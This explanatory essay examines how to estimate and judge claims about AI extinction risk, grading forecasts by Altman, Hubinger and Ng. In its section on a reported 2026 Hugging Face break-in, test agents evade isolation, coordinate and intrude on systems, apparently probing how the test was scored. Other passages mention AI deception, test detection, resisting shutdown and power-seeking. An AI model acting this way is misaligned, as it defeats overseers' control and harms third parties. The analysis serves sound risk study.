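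It is uncertain how much people can learn about the risk of extinction from small disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody knows of such a rule for AI accidents. Frequent small accidents might mean that AI is hard to control, or developers might learn enough from them to prevent a large one.

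### Joe Carlsmith's six premises

Another approach is to break the claim into premises and estimate the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

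| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understand its situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems with the intended aims than to build faulty ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the faulty systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
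| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, though he later raised it to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises. Raising each of the first five by ten points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives under 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 40% or 50%, so the method can't produce a precise estimate.

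Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this way of reasoning tends to produce estimates that are too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say that any step is nearly certain, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when judging a later one. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they must be very capable and the usual safeguards must have failed, so the fifth premise should be more likely than it seems today. But governments would also be very alarmed by then, which should make it less likely.

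One way to check for this mistake is to write a second chain for survival, listing everything that has to go right. Nate Soares thinks many things have to go right, and multiplying their probabilities would make survival look unlikely. If someone's two chains give a 5% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of survival, at least one of them is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

Single numbers also hide how unsure people are about each step. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a range of probabilities for each step and calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI that people can't control. He argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty is so wide, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if he is right about that, a decision-maker needs the mean, because it gives the overall chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 60% chance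 that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 25%. The risk is probably low, but the overall chance of disaster is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 25%, or 10.6%.

Breaking a claim about extinction into steps at least lets experts examine them one at a time. When Scripps News asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a much cleverer AI might trick somebody into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replied that biological parts don't simply fall into place, and that if they did, "drug design would be very easy". His objection is an informed reason to think this route to extinction is less likely, but it doesn't apply to routes that don't need a virus, and it would carry less weight if AI became very good at designing drugs.

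### Are these numbers worse than no numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, but nothing is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence. She can calculate it from a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but there is no such theory of technology and politics. Or she can ask people to trust her judgment because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody should believe an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year, because the subjects are too different.

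They add that exaggerated estimates of rare events are especially hard to detect from forecasters' records. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. They calculate that a grader would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

This overstates the difficulty, because the grader doesn't have to use the forecaster's average score. She could look only at the events the forecaster gave a 1% chance. If each event's true probability were one in a million, then probably none of about 300 independent events would happen, and that would be evidence of roughly 20 to 1 that 1% was too high. Researchers could run such a test on rare events in politics or engineering. It would show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but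 not whether she exaggerates the probability of human extinction, so the comparison with the aliens still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they support numerical forecasts on most other subjects. They worry about vague fears becoming exact-looking numbers that politicians then turn back into vague feelings. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

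The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If a precaution has a cost-loss threshold of 1%, a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Leaving the number unstated makes that judgement harder for others to criticise. A risk researcher, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, adds that we only really care about p(doom) as it relates to specific decisions, so he would work out the thresholds first. For example, if every plausible estimate is above the threshold for independent testing, nobody needs to settle whether the risk is 2% or 20% to decide on testing.

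Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is more about politics than probability. They think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before, for example, banning open models. It is a weaker objection to precautions that impose little burden, and they favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

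They examine several reasons why estimates may be too high but set aside reasons why estimates may be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. One reason estimates may be too low, noted by a reader of Hanania's article, is that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake, like cancelling a vaccination programme because doctors expect few cases of measles. Forecasters could prevent this misunderstanding by giving one number for a world with new rules and another for a world without them.

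### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

People can also assess a claim about extinction by examining its arguments before its numbers. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates were confrontational and not a good way to find the truth, and instead wrote an open letter with four arguments. In his written reply, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", which has no bearing on who is right, but he also answered each argument.

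Pinker first argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also thinks its knowledge of the world is limited, because it can learn only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that he needs only the common-sense idea that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests. He accepts that today's systems are uneven, but expects that if they keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the tasks AI does worst. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper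 arguing that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though people can disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one.

Alexander also has the better record here, at least by his own account. In 2022 he predicted that later models would solve simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but they did. Their success is fair evidence against the view that AI systems were about to stop improving. Alexander admits that progress will level off at some point, and past improvement doesn't show where. He argues only that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability.

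Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer with test scores. Even a brilliant AI might have to wait ten years to learn how a drug affects people over that time. Such delays would slow a superintelligence in medicine and engineering, though perhaps not much in hacking, where an experiment takes seconds. The need for experiments would therefore slow some routes to disaster, but it doesn't rule out the others.

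The dispute about intelligence mainly concerns Carlsmith's first premise. Even if Alexander were completely right and that premise rose from 65% to 100%, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5% to 8%. The total depends much more on what capable systems would try to do. Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't supply any particular goal, so there is no reason to assume a clever machine would want to dominate people. He also thought it incoherent to imagine a system clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

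Nick Bostrom and others reply that a machine could seek domination without wanting it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. A machine might also understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, because training had given it a slightly different aim. Whether machines behave in these ways can be tested by experiment, unlike the general question of whether they can be intelligent. Researchers can measure how often AI systems exceed their instructions, hide what they have done or resist being shut down.

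### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had tried to isolate from one another. Hundreds of them communicated anyway and helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described the break-in as "partly what AI doomers have worried about for a long time". METR reported in August, after investigating, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

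People like Hubinger and Soares would have predicted something like this incident. They expect capable agents to find methods nobody intended, get around restrictions and work together, even when the goal is trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor could also have predicted it, as the kind of accident that follows when a company tests a powerful tool carelessly. They would add that the company then improves its safeguards, as people did with earlier technologies. The incident is more surprising to anyone who thought agents were too unreliable to carry out a long attack together, or that a leading developer could contain its own tests.

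How far such an incident should move an estimate depends on how probable it was under each view. The probabilities in the table are invented, and "dangerous" means a world in which AI will eventually cause extinction.

| Chance of such an incident if the world is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 1% becomes | An estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
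| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% | 31% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. Software companies have always had security failures, so an incident was fairly likely even in a safe world. But the scale of the unplanned cooperation makes this one more worrying than an ordinary failure. Raising an estimate from 1% to 50% because of it would be an overreaction, but it would also be a mistake to dismiss it because nobody died.

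The incident is evidence that agents will break rules to reach a goal, and that their developer may be slow to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That counts against LeCun's confidence that people will develop countermeasures in time, though the damage was recoverable, which counts slightly in his favour. The agents don't appear to have been trying to gain lasting power, and the break-in doesn't help to answer Xing's question about how software would kill people in the physical world.

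The Hugging Face incident also comes close to meeting the leading indicator from the adversarial collaboration. The agents got into computers they had no permission to use, but the indicator requires an evaluator to find that a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If an evaluator finds this before 2030, the participants can compare the finding with their earlier estimates. Most people who commented on the Hugging Face incident hadn't recorded estimates beforehand, and people can easily believe after a striking event that they had expected it.

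In Shapira's debate *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", though he expects events "way, way crazier" than the Hugging Face incident. He argues that no single AI can run away with the future, because many AIs will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a serious argument for a low probability. But a probability of exactly 0% or 100% stays the same whatever the likelihood ratio, so neither he nor someone certain of doom could revise their estimate after the next incident.

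## What do the tests say about three public statements?

Sam Altman, Evan Hubinger and Andrew Ng have each made a well-known statement about the future of AI. Altman's is hopeful, Hubinger's fearful and Ng's dismissive, but a fair reader would test all three the same way. This means splitting each claim into its parts, checking what evidence existed when the speaker made it, considering what the speaker stands to gain from it, grading any predictions that can now be checked, and asking what stakes would justify the tone. The reader would then give a verdict and a level of confidence in it.

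| Part | Altman, June 2025 | Hubinger, September 2026 | Ng, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI finds new insights; robots work in the real world; abundance | AI kills all humans | No extinction; engineers fix the faults |
| Probability | "Likely" for insights, "may" for robots, near certainty for abundance | More than 10% | Close to zero, judging by "ridiculous" |
| Date | 2026, 2027 and the 2030s | September 2036 | None |
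| Conditions | Good governance and safe AI, for abundance only | None stated | Engineers keep finding and fixing faults (implied) |

### Altman's dated steps

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2025 had already brought AI agents capable of "real cognitive work". He added that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. His 2025 claim described what he thought had already happened, so it does not count as a forecast.

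Altman's prediction for 2026 was bolder when he made it than it looks now. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao still thought olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, and prediction markets gave an AI less than a 20% chance of olympiad gold that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold standard the next month, so Altman may have known of results the public hadn't seen.

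Altman also had public evidence for his prediction. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, so "likely" was defensible. But AlphaEvolve's discovery was arguably already a "novel insight", so the phrase commits Altman to little. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi called Altman's dated predictions bold, but had a reservation about the "may" and the loose terms.

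Altman runs a company that gains when investors expect great things. Even fasterplease, a sympathetic reader, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. So it is better to judge his claims first on evidence that his company didn't produce.

The best such evidence comes from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 of these problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty, and required that a solution be worthy of a high-level journal. The AI must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the official run, each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch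 AI, the research group behind the test, also made attempts with larger budgets.

| Who tried | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | 2 (3%) |
| Each of the four other models, official run | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts, for over $220,000 | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, human or AI, by 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the 17 solutions to a release by OpenAI in October. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". The scores may understate what AI can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job. OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

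### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers about one problem, the model succeeded on 9% of the problems at best.

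Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that an incorrect sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. If it did, the 9% success rate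 is weak evidence of how well it would do on problems other people chose.

A mathematician still has to confirm that a Lean proof's formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same model's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the result's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, however.

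Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Outsiders also can't yet check the 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, that OpenAI announced in late October 2026, because the company withheld the text while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it.

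Altman's forecast can still be correct despite all of this, because he predicted only that systems capable of novel insights would arrive. One good example is enough, and Epoch AI has five. It ran the attempts itself and published its code, and a program checked the proofs. The Decoder noted that OpenAI funded an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, but funding can't make a faulty proof pass the checker. The 2026 step of his forecast was correct, with roughly 95% confidence. If "likely" meant 55 to 80%, Altman's Brier score for that step is between 0.04 and 0.20, though one correct prediction is very little evidence of skill.

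Altman's prediction for 2027 is too vague to grade. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, and "may" allows for any result. A grader could fix this by choosing a stricter version now, such as a robot on public sale by the end of 2027 that can do eight of ten ordinary chores in a home it has never seen. If Altman objects that he meant something easier, he should specify what he meant.

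### Altman's promise of abundance

Altman's larger promise is that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant". He added that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the same promise about electricity in 1954. Nuclear power stations worked, but they were expensive to build and run, and households still pay for electricity. One failed promise is not much of a base rate, but it shows that a technology can succeed without becoming nearly free.

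Altman does give a mechanism. He expects robots to build more robots and data centres until AI costs little more than the electricity it uses. Routine answers are already very cheap. By his figures, an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 20,000 queries. Research of the quality of Astra's work on the Erdős problems costs far more, at $47 to $1,384 for each successful attempt.

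Success in mathematics adds little support for this promise. A computer can check a proof without building or testing anything physical, while a new medicine needs trials and a new power station needs years of construction. Altman also says abundance depends on good governance, and he wants developers to solve the alignment problem before they spread superintelligence widely. His forecast is therefore conditional, although it sounds like a promise, and he gives no probability of either happening.

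He also assumes that people can recover from their mistakes, since he expects some things to go "really wrong" and society to adapt quickly. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took his thesis to be that AI is "all upside", which is unfair because he warns that whole classes of jobs will disappear. But he never mentions extinction, although ten years earlier he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. A reader who knew that would find the word "gentle" less reassuring. Hope for abundance is reasonable, but Altman's near certainty is unwarranted. That verdict deserves fairly high confidence, perhaps 85%, because it depends on what he left out, not on how the 2030s turn out.

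### Evan Hubinger's 10%

According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". The outcome and the deadline are precise, but the probability is less so, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

He gave some reasons. According to Gaydio, he thinks the risk from present models is low but fears that AI will build smarter versions of itself until it becomes superintelligent, which he wrote "is happening faster than we thought". He also acknowledged that researchers have no clear plan for controlling such systems, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe: people use AI as a weapon, or they lose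 control of it. Hubinger's reasons concern loss of control, but GDN Online noted that he didn't explain how AI would then wipe people out.

If present models pose little risk, his figure is roughly the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of death would give 10%, and so would 80% and 12.5%. Sceptics can dispute either number. Prospect reports that some early AI researchers expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades of 1956, and that a computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997. This is a reason to doubt experts' dates, though more recently forecasting panels have expected advances later than they came.

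The median researcher in the latest large survey also said 10%, but for a broader outcome and without Hubinger's ten-year limit, so Hubinger's claim is considerably stronger. It is also a personal assessment, and tbreak found no published forecast from Anthropic with the same probability.

Hubinger's interest is mixed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a researcher who studies a danger may attract more money and attention if people think the danger is large. But he leads the team that is supposed to find a plan, so admitting that there isn't one reflects badly on his work. Gaydio also mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. That is a fair reason to ask whether the company acts on its fears, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk.

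People who hear "10% in ten years" often convert it to 1% a year. If h is the risk each year and it stays constant, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − h)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives

h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or just over 1% a year. The arithmetic is correct, but a constant rate fits Hubinger's reasons badly. He thinks today's risk is low and that a particular development would raise it. Much of the uncertainty also concerns one question, whether people can control a superintelligence, and the answer won't be drawn afresh every January. The table shows three ways to reach the same 10%.

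| How the risk is spread | In the first year | Total after four years | In the tenth year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 4.1% | 1.05% | 10% |
| Roughly doubles every year | 0.01% | 0.15% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All in the fifth year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose humanity reaches September 2030 unharmed. With a constant rate, the risk over the remaining six years would be 6.1%. If the risk doubles every year, it would be 9.9%, almost as high as at the start, so four quiet years would be no reason to relax. Anyone who believes the risk doubles every year also can't cite quiet years as support. They need other evidence, such as AI systems doing more of the work of building their successors.

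Whether alarm is warranted depends less on the exact probability. By Charles Jones's figures, even a 1% risk would justify spending $3,000 per American to cut that risk by a tenth. *AI might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the danger at perhaps 1 or 2% and still calls for far more work on alignment.

We can therefore be highly confident that Hubinger's alarm is warranted, even if his figure is ten times too high. The figure may be right, but it is poorly supported. He gave too few reasons to prefer it to 2% or 30%, and he didn't say what would change his mind.

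### Andrew Ng and the aeroplanes

Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, which both teach people about AI online. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he called a company's claim that it could wipe out humanity "a ridiculous statement for any business to make", because "technology just doesn't work that way". NDTV Profit (2026) also quotes him as saying of the Hugging Face break-in that "these are engineering problems to be solved".

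Ng's remark about engineering doesn't support his remark about extinction. Bridges collapse because of engineering problems, and Hubinger's team is trying to solve an engineering problem. Calling it that doesn't show whether engineers will solve it in time. Ng also said it made no sense to ascribe a soul to AI, but an AI wouldn't need a soul to be dangerous. The same article reports Geoffrey Hinton's warning that an AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. Ng would need to explain why that can't happen.

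Ng accused AI companies of stoking fear to gain publicity, investment and favourable rules. He has interests too, since his companies sell AI courses and he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. But he has held similar views for years. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though he allowed that such robots might exist in the far future. His objection then was about timing. The claim that technology doesn't work that way is much larger and needs more support.

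His comparison with aviation is the best part of his case. "We can't control airplanes perfectly," he said, but engineers have made them safer by finding and fixing one problem after another. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold drop.

Airlines could learn from crashes because almost everyone in the world survived each one, and investigators could recover the flight recorders and publish the cause. Regulators could also ground a dangerous aircraft. Even so, the system sometimes failed. An automatic control that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals contributed to two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

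AI developers have some of this. After the Hugging Face incident, METR investigated and published its findings, and Ng credits OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, much as an airline might ground a suspect aircraft, but it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Aircraft inspectors don't have to deal with aircraft that deceive them, and aircraft makers don't expect their next model to be harder to control than the last.

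Whether aviation's method carries over to AI depends on how fast engineers learn compared with how fast the danger grows. As an invented example, suppose 20 serious AI incidents lie ahead, each with a 0.5% chance of irreversible harm. The chance of at least one such disaster is 9.5%. If engineers learn enough from each incident to cut the next one's risk by a tenth, the total falls to 4.3%. If AI's growing power instead raises each incident's risk by a tenth over the last, the total is 25%. Ng's optimism requires the risk to fall roughly as it does in the 4.3% case, and to start much lower than 0.5%.

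He didn't say what would count against his view, but his comparison suggests some tests. He would be wrong about the method if similar break-ins kept happening after developers had repaired the known faults, or if each generation of models did worse on the same safety tests. Evidence that models can routinely recognise a test and hide their behaviour would count against his view even more, because engineers can't fix faults they don't see.

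Ng's calm depends on the assumptions that every mistake will be recoverable and that heavy regulation would do real damage, particularly to developers of free models. He is right about the damage known so far, and "engineering problems" is a warranted description of the Hugging Face incident (moderate confidence). "Ridiculous" is not a warranted description of the extinction risk (about 80% confidence), because it implies a probability near zero and he gives no argument strong enough to support one.

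### How a fair opponent could reach other verdicts

Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on what counts as an insight. Scientific American examined one of Astra's results in pure mathematics and found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". An opponent who thinks an insight must be a profound new idea could say that the systems Altman predicted haven't arrived. That standard seems too strict, because most human mathematicians also build on published ideas, but Altman chose a phrase vague enough that people can reasonably disagree about it. A more generous reader could also excuse his certainty about abundance by arguing that nobody takes a visionary essay for a forecast.

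Whether Hubinger's statement seems warranted depends on how likely the reader thought extinction was before he spoke. A reader with good reasons to put it at 0.01% might raise that estimate severalfold because of recent incidents and still be far below 1%. She could reasonably call his tone alarmist and support only cheap precautions, such as independent tests. Nate Soares, who expects disaster if companies continue, could instead call Hubinger's 10% misleadingly low.

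Ng called the claim ridiculous "for any business to make", so he may have been mocking companies that advertise their own danger, which would make his tone much easier to defend. He also accepted that there is "important engineering work to be done". But the reason he gave was the nature of technology, which goes well beyond what companies should say in public. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would find "ridiculous" accurate, but would have to explain how anyone could know the risk is that small.
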